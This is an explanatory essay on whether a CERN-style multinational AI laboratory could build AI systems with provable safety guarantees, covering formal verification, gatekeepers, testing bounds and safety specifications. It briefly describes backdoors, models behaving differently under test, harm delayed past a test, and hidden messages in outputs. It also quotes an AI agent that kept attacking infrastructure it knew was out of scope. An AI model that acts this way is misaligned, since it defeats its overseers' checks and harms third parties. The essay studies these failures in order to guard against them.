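# Could a CERN-like consortium build AI systems with provable guarantees?

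## What a CERN for AI is and what a provable guarantee is

A CERN for AI is a proposed laboratory that several states would fund together, for artificial intelligence research too large for any one of them. It is modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A provable guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that can be proved mathematically from stated assumptions, much as a theorem in geometry is proved from axioms. Engineers already have such guarantees for some computer chips and some critical software, but nobody has one for the overall behaviour of a modern chatbot. Some supporters of a CERN for AI want it to build AI systems that have guarantees.

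### The physics laboratory

CERN began in 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne. Going by the chronology in Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, the founders then needed about three and a half years to settle on a site, financing and a treaty. Twelve states signed the treaty in 1953, among them France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia, and it took effect on 29 September 1954, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. They pooled their money because accelerators, which drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions, were expensive. Higher energies required larger machines, and no country in post-war Europe was going to pay for the next one alone.

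The founders had a diplomatic aim too. Kamran Naim, CERN's head of open science, noted in a talk reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026) that the laboratory started only nine years after the war ended. The convention commits CERN to making its scientific results generally available, and Naim described this openness as "a mechanism of trust". At the same event, CERN physicist Pippa Wells attributed the laboratory's long life partly to the treaty, because a commitment between states outlasts the governments that make it.

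CERN has 25 member states. Each has a seat on the Council, which makes all the important decisions, and each pays according to an agreed scale. For 2026, Germany's share of the contributions is 20.4%, about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's is 0.17%, about 2 million. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists revenues of 1.44 billion francs and expenses of 1.40 billion for 2025. That year CERN employed the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, plus 1,235 fellows and graduates, while 12,639 "users" came from other institutions to work on the experiments. CERN builds and runs the accelerators but covers only part of the cost of the experiments. The large experiments, such as ATLAS and CMS, are self-governing collaborations of thousands of scientists from more than a hundred institutes.

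### One name for several proposals

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the security-policy centre GCSP. People have since used the phrase for projects with little in common. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. That count comes second-hand from a reply, drafted with the AI model Claude, in the comments under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The reply lists four different aims among these proposals and projects: a public counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, computing capacity for Europe, and a joint project to build the most advanced models.

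That last aim has the most political backing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of states could feasibly build them, and needs to if its members want to keep their sovereignty. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at the AI company OpenAI, sketches a more drastic version that would combine the existing frontier efforts in one secure project, but presents it as a scenario for discussion without fully defending it. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge would also centralise the training of frontier models, and would add a monitoring agency that could cut off a country's chip imports, according to the grant summary in Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head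 of Google DeepMind, has shown some sympathy for collaboration too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him about a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," Hassabis replied, adding that he had always dreamed of the laboratories collaborating scientifically as general AI drew near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Other writers use "CERN for AI" to mean a centre that studies safety and leaves building products to companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The paper lists this project separately from a body for spreading access to the technology, so it evidently treats the two as different jobs. Chatham House, the London think tank, adds that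 such a centre would need its own data centres and people to manage its relations with commercial laboratories.

Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine starts from the problem that academics cannot afford to do AI research at scale. Baldi estimates that plans for small clusters of universities to share computer centres costing 10 to 100 million dollars fall short by at least a factor of a hundred. That puts the need at a billion dollars or more, in the range of a large collider or a space telescope.

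The European Commission uses the label even more loosely. It told Swissinfo that its reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, where CERN has its seat. Science|Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that the Commission's initiatives lack what made CERN work, including decades of funding secured by treaty and a single site with a critical mass of talent and equipment. CERN itself is not building any of these projects. Its October 2026 agreement with the French company Mistral concerns a model of particle collisions.

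The choice among these versions matters a lot for provable guarantees. A merged project would own the strongest models and could decide how to build them. A safety centre would depend on companies for access to models, and a computing facility would let each professor choose a problem. A laboratory meant to deliver systems with guarantees would be most like the safety centre, but it would have to build systems as well as study them.

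### Testing a program and proving it correct

A tester can run a program that sorts numbers into ascending order on many lists, but cannot try them all. If every list has ten whole numbers and each number takes up 32 bits of memory, there are 2³²⁰ possible lists, or about 10⁹⁶. Testing them all at a billion lists a second would take about 10⁸⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even then, the program might fail on a list of eleven numbers. Tests can also miss errors that aren't rare. For example, a program that silently drops repeated numbers will pass every test whose list has no repeats.

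In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every input. A computer checks each step of the proof. The specification for sorting a list of numbers has two clauses. Each number in the output must be no larger than the next, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

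Suppose the program returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets aside the first number, *x*, sorts the rest the same way, and then inserts *x* just before the first number that is at least as large as *x*, or at the end if there is none.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is in order and has nothing missing. Suppose the program handles every list of length *n* correctly and is given one of length *n* + 1. It sets *x* aside and sorts the remaining *n* numbers, which by assumption come back complete and in order. Every number before the place where *x* goes in is smaller than *x*. The number just after that place is at least as large as *x*, and so are all the later ones, because the remaining numbers were already in order. The result is therefore in order and contains every number from the original list. Since the program is correct for length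 zero, and being correct for length *n* makes it correct for length *n* + 1, it is correct for every length. It also always finishes, because each round sorts a shorter list than the one before. The proof applies to any list, so half a page covers more cases than any tester could run.

People write such arguments in a proof assistant, a program like Lean in which a small checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is quick. They add that the checker for MetaMath, an older system, is 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so the person or machine that finds a proof need not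 be trustworthy.

We still have to trust the axioms, the checker and the specification. Hardly anyone disputes the axioms, which are the ordinary rules of logic and arithmetic. An error in the checker could let a false proof through, so its designers keep it short enough for people to read, and others can write a second checker to compare. The specification is the weak point, because a checker can't detect that its author meant something else. A proof that a program meets the wrong specification is valid but useless. The proof in the sorting example also treats a list as a mathematical object, whereas a real computer has limited memory and occasionally faulty chips. The guarantee holds on a real machine only as far as the mathematical description fits it.

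### Neural networks

Unlike the sorting program, most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which turn one set of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with what the examples call for, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, contains billions of weights or more. The code that runs the network is short and engineers understand it well, but almost everything interesting about the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and training produces no explanation of what they are for. The proof for the sorting program uses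 the purpose of the line that puts *x* back in its place, but usually nobody could state the purpose of a single weight in a language model.

A trained network is a definite mathematical function, so one can in principle prove theorems about it. One difficulty is the network's size. Another is that much of what people want from networks has no specification like the two clauses for sorting. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like.

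### Where the two ideas meet

*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would pioneer trustworthy general-purpose AI. The first of the lab's four areas of work would be fundamental research into reliability and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). Another programme would scale up the approaches that succeed. Proof-based methods would fit both stages. The lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, or roughly seven times CERN's annual spending each year.

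Even so, the analogy with CERN does not extend to the cost of equipment. CERN's founders bought a machine that nobody else in Europe could afford, whereas AI companies can already afford theirs. CFG notes that Microsoft planned to spend 80 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025 alone. A public laboratory therefore needs a different justification, which is to do work that the companies would otherwise neglect. Building systems with provable guarantees is a plausible candidate. It would also suit a group of states that do not wholly trust one another, because any member could run the checker itself. This would give them stronger grounds for trust than CERN's open publication does, though a laboratory with valuable models to protect could hardly publish everything.

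Tegmark and Omohundro make the far bolder claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of abilities. However intelligent a system becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore demand a proof of safety before any risky action and check it with little computation, without having to trust the AI that produced it. Where no proof exists, they think a malicious AGI will very likely find the gap and exploit it. In their plan, AI would discover useful algorithms and knowledge, people would write the specifications with AI's help, and AI would then produce ordinary code with a proof that it meets them. The hardware would run only code that carries such a proof. Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they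 consider too messy to verify easily. The plan also covers physical equipment, so a DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not start without a proof that the job was safe.

Read narrowly, the claim is close to true by definition, since a guarantee in the strict sense is a proof. The practical claim requires more, and it has the same weak point as the sorting example, on a much larger scale. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who steals a valid password has not violated that specification. A proof that a strand of DNA is harmless would need a mathematical description of human biology good enough to define harm, which is far more than a sorted list requires. The logic in their argument is sound, but a clever adversary would attack the description of the world it starts from.

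None of this makes the project hopeless, since a bound that rests on a few well-tested assumptions can be worth far more than a long record of passed tests. The question is whether a laboratory funded by several states could build AI systems that people would choose to use, and prove limits on their behaviour that still hold outside the laboratory. Much depends on which limits it tries to prove. Proving that a controller will keep a power grid within safe voltages is very different from proving that a chatbot will never produce a harmful sentence.

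## Choosing what the guarantee covers and how strong it is

A consortium first has to decide whether its guarantee will cover the AI model itself, each output the model produces, or the enclosure in which the model runs. The guarantee's strength can range from a statistical estimate to a complete proof.

### The model, its outputs or its enclosure

A guarantee about the model is a theorem that the trained network's output has some stated property for every possible input. The theorem would hold wherever anyone ran the network, but it would no longer apply once someone retrained it, because it concerns one particular set of weights. This kind of guarantee is also the hardest to get. Researchers can prove bounds on the behaviour of small networks, but Omohundro doubts that their methods will be practical for transformers, the design behind today's language models. The theorem also would not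 cover the consequences of the network's outputs. It could establish that the network never recommends a dose above 10 milligrams, but not that the recommended dose never harms the patient, because that depends on the patient.

A guarantee about outputs doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A separate program checks each output before it takes effect and blocks any that fail. This works only where someone can state precisely what makes an output acceptable, as with a pump setting, a piece of code or a DNA sequence on an approved list. An output can also pass the check and cause harm that the specification didn't cover. For example, the design for a machine part might meet every engineering requirement but contain a hidden message to whoever reads it.

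The enclosure consists of the computers, network links and other equipment around the model. Its designers might prove that data can leave through only one channel, or that the chips stop working after a set date. Those limits hold whatever the model computes, so they are much firmer than instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an AI agent in a hacking incident that described an attack on external infrastructure as "outside intended scope" but continued because other agents were doing the same. But an enclosure does not limit what passes through the permitted channel, so a perfectly enclosed chatbot could still talk a user into something dangerous. Enclosures are also physical, so proofs about them depend on assumptions about hardware. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses the same memory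 cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that the program cannot alter the neighbouring cells assumes that bits change only when something writes to them.

A consortium that chooses to guarantee outputs will also need some enclosure, because even a perfect output checker is no use if the model can reach the outside world by another route.

### Specification, world model and verifier

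*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for such guarantees. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper describes a family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, that all have three parts. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier checks whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can audit.

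A gatekeeper uses these parts to decide whether an AI's output may take effect. Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and every ten hours it proposes a new pumping rate. The specification requires the water to stay between 1 and 9 metres deep. In the world model, the pump raises the level at the chosen rate while the town's water use lowers it by anything from 0 to 0.2 metres an hour. The water is 5 metres deep, and the AI proposes to add 0.3 metres an hour. After *t* hours the level must lie between 5 + 0.1*t* and 5 + 0.3*t*, so over ten hours it never drops below 5 metres or rises above 8, and the gatekeeper allows the proposal. If the AI had proposed 0.5 metres an hour, the level could have reached 10 metres, so the gatekeeper would have refused and handed the pump to a simple backup controller.

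The AI may have chosen its rate by weighing electricity prices, weather forecasts and many other factors, but the gatekeeper doesn't need to consider any of them. In harder problems, the check itself may be difficult to work out. The AI then has to supply a proof along with its answer, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a burst water main drains the tank by a metre an hour, the approved setting will let the level fall below 1 metre in less than six hours, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model while the system is in use. When the two disagree, a trusted backup takes over. Switching the system off instead may be unsafe, for example if it is controlling a moving car. They also suggest approving outputs only for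 a limited time, because a short period is easier to verify than an unlimited one.

A real guarantee can leave most of the risk uncovered. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), a sceptical LessWrong post by Andrew Dickson, gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to establish that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The tool did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer.

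The gatekeeper has one large practical advantage for a consortium. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers must repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, whereas a good specification and verifier can serve many systems with little extra work. A public laboratory could therefore build gatekeepers for models that companies train, and keep using them as those models improve, without first having to get ahead of the companies in training models.

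### From tests to proofs

Guaranteed safe AI does not always require a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative guarantee | Nothing measurable |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised (1), standardised (2) or filled in at random from a template (3) | The system passed these cases |
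| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, using only outputs (4) or internal states as well (5) | The search found no failure |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input, at level 7 starting where trouble seems likeliest | An estimate that would become exact if the sampling ran forever |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far | A limit on what a finite run has missed |
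| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The true probability, relative to the world model, is no higher than the bound |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same bound, which people can check for themselves |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The important jump is from 7 to 8. At level 7, the estimate improves as the computer runs longer, but nobody can tell how far off it is at any given point. At level 8, people can tell, so they know when to stop the run. Level 10 adds little where a formal proof exists, because people can read the short program that checks the proof and leave the proof itself to the computer.

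The scale measures how good the evidence is, not how small the risk is. A level 9 verifier might soundly prove that a system fails at most 30% of the time, but that bound would be too weak to be useful. Dickson objects that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high for a DNA synthesis machine. Attackers make this worse because they don't pick their inputs at random. If one harmful order in a million gets past the check, an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Against attackers, a bound therefore has to hold for each input separately, and probability can cover only what the attacker can't choose, such as whether a sensor breaks.

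### What a clean test record is worth

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

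A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and if one of them fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Similarly, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles, which is a little generous, because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of a clean million miles.

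Small risks also add up. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong can be as high as 10%. This bound is the sum of the risks of the individual steps, so it holds even if the failures are connected. If they are independent, the figure is only slightly lower, at 9.5%. To keep the risk for the whole task below one in a million, each step's risk would have to stay below one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion trials without a failure. Similarly, a service that answers a million questions a day with a failure rate of one in a million fails about once a day.

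Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two safeguards each miss one case in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss the same case only one time in a million. Testing each safeguard to the one-in-a-thousand standard takes about 3,000 trials, while testing directly for one in a million takes about three million. But independence is doubtful for neural networks, because two networks that learned from similar data will tend to make the same mistakes.

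All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Omohundro accepts that tests give genuine bounds when this is true and nobody is trying to cause a failure. But conditions change, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They also note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the worst case, someone could plant a backdoor that testers have no practical hope of finding without the secret trigger, or the model could detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An attacker needs only one case that fails, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

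### Why there is no universal checker

No program can read the code of an arbitrary AI system and always decide correctly whether the system is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly, in finite time, whether it has the property. The theorem covers only behaviour, not structure. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a structural question, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, is easy to decide.

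The proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can always do this, because someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of the algorithm's answer. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program ever opens a certain safe. If one could, we could take any program *M* and build a new one that runs *M* with its outputs blocked, then opens the safe if *M* stops. Checking the new program would reveal whether *M* stops, which would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any other property that the theorem covers.

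The theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles every program, always answers and is always right. It does not prevent a proof about any particular useful program. The theorem covers the property "sorts every list correctly", for example, yet the proof for the sorting program took half a page. A checker can also avoid the difficulty by rejecting every program it cannot settle. A gatekeeper does this, so it turns away some programs that are in fact safe.

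*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that judges programs written by an AI, where a program is unsafe if it ever opens a particular safe. It shows that no finite set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Running a program until it opens the safe confirms that it is unsafe, but no finite run can confirm that a program will never open it. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

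Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given set of rules will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify it, because it would then open the safe, so it searches forever and does nothing. A gatekeeper loses nothing of value by refusing this program, but it must be able to admit the programs that people need. Pérez-Acle proves that it can whenever some checkable set contains all of those programs and no forbidden ones. Engineers already rely on such sets. For example, the eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

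In simulations, Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe program whose status was known. But programs written to defeat a particular checker fooled every checker that stopped before the full time limit. This is a strong argument for demanding proofs from a capable AI. An AI can get a harmful program past a test by delaying the harm until the test is over, but a gatekeeper that insists on a valid proof will reject the program.

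Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state, but a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, too many to check in practice. A time limit also makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right must, on some programs, take about as long as the limit allows. For those programs, checking saves little time over running the program in a sealed environment and watching what it does.

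In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that, because of Rice's theorem, AI systems should be built from parts with proven properties and should be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already stops, since it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in theory check all 2ᴸ inputs. Melo and colleagues also propose an alternative that needs less computation, an output filter that replaces any output that fails a check with a default that passes. This filter is a gatekeeper, though they don't call it that, and they acknowledge that the check is hard to define.

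Gumbau Mezquita draws a much more pessimistic conclusion, that no AI can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time, but the argument does not support it. A general AI could rewrite itself, and it is true that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its safety will survive the next rewrite. But a fixed gatekeeper can reject every rewrite that comes without a proof that it preserves safety, so each accepted version is as safe as the one before. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervising AI would have to be just as general, and so would need a supervisor of its own, but a small proof checker is enough to do the supervising.

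Generality does not in itself rule out a guarantee. Suppose an interpreter runs any program but discards every message to an address that isn't on a list. It can compute anything that a computer can, and a short proof shows that it never sends a message to any other address. The interpreter gives up only the behaviour that the guarantee was meant to prevent, though Gumbau Mezquita would call this a sacrifice of generality.

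The amount of computation required is the more serious obstacle to verifying the model itself. Großmann lists results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The problem is harder still for one idealised kind of transformer. Großmann notes that these are worst cases. They leave open how hard it would be to verify a network designed to be verified.

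### Does every safe system have a proof?

In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro wrote that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds". This sounds like the reverse of Rice's theorem. If it were true, a missing proof would only mean that nobody had searched hard enough.

The theorem is narrower. In first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it holds in every model of them, meaning every structure that fits the axioms. Omohundro includes this condition in another comment in the same discussion, but the bolder version omits it. A real system is only one structure. Suppose the water tank never overflows because the town always happens to use at least 0.1 metres an hour. If the axioms allow the town to use nothing, there is no proof that the tank is safe, even though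 it is. An engineer could add the minimum as an axiom, but would then need evidence for it. Omohundro advises following the cryptographers, who state their unproven assumptions openly and keep them few.

Even with a perfect description, some true claims about safety could not be proved from a given set of axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable, and some of these are statements about safety. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and opens the safe if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never opens the safe, as safety requires. But a proof of this from the axioms would also prove the axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Stronger axioms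 can prove this program safe, but the same problem then arises for a program that searches the stronger axioms for a contradiction. Gumbau Mezquita uses incompleteness to argue against safety proofs but wrongly treats first-order logic as too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Peano arithmetic in its standard form is a first-order theory, and both of Gödel's theorems apply to it.

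Omohundro is right about one large class of systems. If a claim concerns a fixed number of steps on a fully described digital computer with finitely many possible inputs, a complete record of every run is a proof. That proof would be long, because it would have to cover as many runs as exhaustive testing. A shorter proof may exist, but the completeness theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

Omohundro's more practical argument, which doesn't rely on Gödel, is that a programmer with good reason to trust a piece of code must have some argument for why it works. Writing out such an argument formally usually makes it only four to ten times longer. If nobody can give even an informal argument, people should be wary of relying on the code. A consortium could choose its guarantees by starting with systems whose designers can already explain why they cannot fail. The designers of a gatekeeper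 can explain this because nothing takes effect until it has passed the check, but nobody can yet give such an explanation for the weights of a large language model.

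## Writing the safety specification

Suppose a consortium is building a gatekeeper for an AI that runs a power grid, and its funders require that the AI not cause blackouts. No verifier can check that requirement as written, because it doesn't specify how many homes must lose power for an event to count as a blackout, how long the guarantee must hold, or how to tell a blackout caused by the AI from one caused by a storm.

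### From a wish to a formula

Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", and either can have a time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a version that also handles probabilities, in which P≥0.99 (…) means the statement in the brackets is at least 99% likely to hold.

A first draft might rely on the grid's frequency, *f*. European grids run at 50 cycles a second, and the frequency sags when demand exceeds supply:

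G (49.5 ≤ *f* ≤ 50.5)

A controller can satisfy this by disconnecting customers whenever supply runs short. The draft forgot the people who use the electricity. A second draft adds *u*, the share of demand that goes unmet:

G (49.5 ≤ *f* ≤ 50.5 and *u* ≤ 1%)

Now the requirement is impossible. A falling tree can cut off more than 1% of demand for a minute whatever the controller does, so no controller has a proof and the gatekeeper would reject them all. A third draft allows for accidents by adding a repair time, a time limit and a probability:

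P≥0.9999 (G≤24h (49.5 ≤ *f* ≤ 50.5 and (if *u* > 1% then F≤5min *u* ≤ 1%)))

In words, there is at least a 99.99% chance that for the next 24 hours the frequency stays in range and any larger shortfall ends within five minutes. But the controller could still cut everyone off for four minutes, restore power for one second, and repeat this all day. It could also leave a village dark from morning to night, as long as the village accounts for less than 1% of demand. A fourth draft closes both gaps with a counter, *T*, for each district. It records how many minutes of the day the district has spent with less than 99% of the power it wanted:

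P≥0.9999 (G≤24h (49.5 ≤ *f* ≤ 50.5 and *T* ≤ 5 min in every district))

A verifier can check this specification against a world model that tracks the frequency and the counters. But the specification doesn't cover the next day, so the controller could meet today's target by draining every battery before midnight. Small risks also add up across grids, so a hundred grids using this controller could have a failure about every hundred days.

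### The main forms of specification

The simplest specifications list forbidden states, such as a frequency outside the permitted range. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics such as Dickson, recommends this form because it doesn't require anyone to write down everything people want. The designers state separately what the system should achieve, and the verifier checks that it does so without entering a forbidden state. The designers can also forbid every state from which a simple backup controller could not recover. That would solve the battery problem, because the backup may be unable to recover a grid whose batteries are empty at midnight.

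A bound on probability over a period, as in the last two drafts, suits systems that face accidents. But if storms alone cause a failure on one day in a thousand, no controller can meet a limit of one in 10,000. The funders asked only that the controller not *cause* blackouts, which calls for a comparison. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme funded by the British agency ARIA, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. This baseline is a poor choice for a power grid, which would soon collapse if its controller did nothing, so almost any controller would look good by comparison. A fairer baseline would be the controller that the AI replaces.

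All these forms set a limit that a system can fully meet. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on such limits because a system that has met its specification gains nothing by going further. By contrast, a controller instructed to make blackouts as rare as possible could always improve its score by shutting down another factory.

A specification can also cover the whole system when nobody can specify its parts. Engineers can require that a self-driving car never hit a pedestrian, even if they can't specify how its camera should recognise one. The proof is then the hard part, because it has to allow for the camera's mistakes.

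### A formal definition of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison with a default into a formula. Let *U* be how good an outcome is for the person affected. The harm of an action is the average, over what might have happened under some default action, of

max(0, *U*(outcome under the default) − *U*(actual outcome))

Taking the maximum with zero means that benefits to some people don't cancel out harm to others. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same, but half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. With no treatment as the default, the second treatment's harm is therefore 0.1 and the first's is zero. Survival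 statistics alone cannot reveal this difference, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Calculating harm requires a causal model of how each outcome depends on the action and the patient's condition.

The choice of default can give odd results. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took that action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) avoids this by using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default level, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative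 would not have turned out worse.

Their own example of a self-driving car shows a problem with this definition. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that option and assumes Bob is right, the manoeuvre becomes a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and say their definition only identifies where the disagreement lies. But a gatekeeper has to settle it. Under the rule "never strictly harm the driver", it would allow or block the manoeuvre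 depending on which options an engineer had listed.

The default level also varies from place to place. Beckers and colleagues observe that withholding a tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, but not one in a European country where nobody expects them. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so states in a consortium could agree on every equation and still disagree about who was harmed.

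The definition works well where the default is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that narrows down the answers a human expert can choose from. The default is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only when it leads the expert into an error they would not have made without it. Under certain assumptions, the software's designers can use past data to estimate or bound the average harm and keep it below a limit that the user sets.

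### Turning intent into requirements

Few organisations could afford to have specialists write every specification by hand, so researchers are trying to automate part of the work. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might want [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed entirely. A language model will follow one reading without confirming it with the user. A formal requirement removes the ambiguity, but only the user knows whether it matches what they wanted.

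Language models can draft useful requirements, though the measured results are modest. On a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, requirements written by older models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. GPT-4's drafts were considerably better than GPT-3.5's, so current models would probably do better still.

Software can also look for gaps in a draft. It takes correct examples of input and output, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The automated check showed that an empty list would always pass, a flaw that the specification for sorting can also have.

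Asking the user works better when the questions are well chosen. TiCoder generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks which output the user wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised their accuracy at judging AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists software with side effects and many interacting parts as an open problem. A grid controller is that kind of software, and it also acts on physical equipment.

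### Checking the specification and setting the risk

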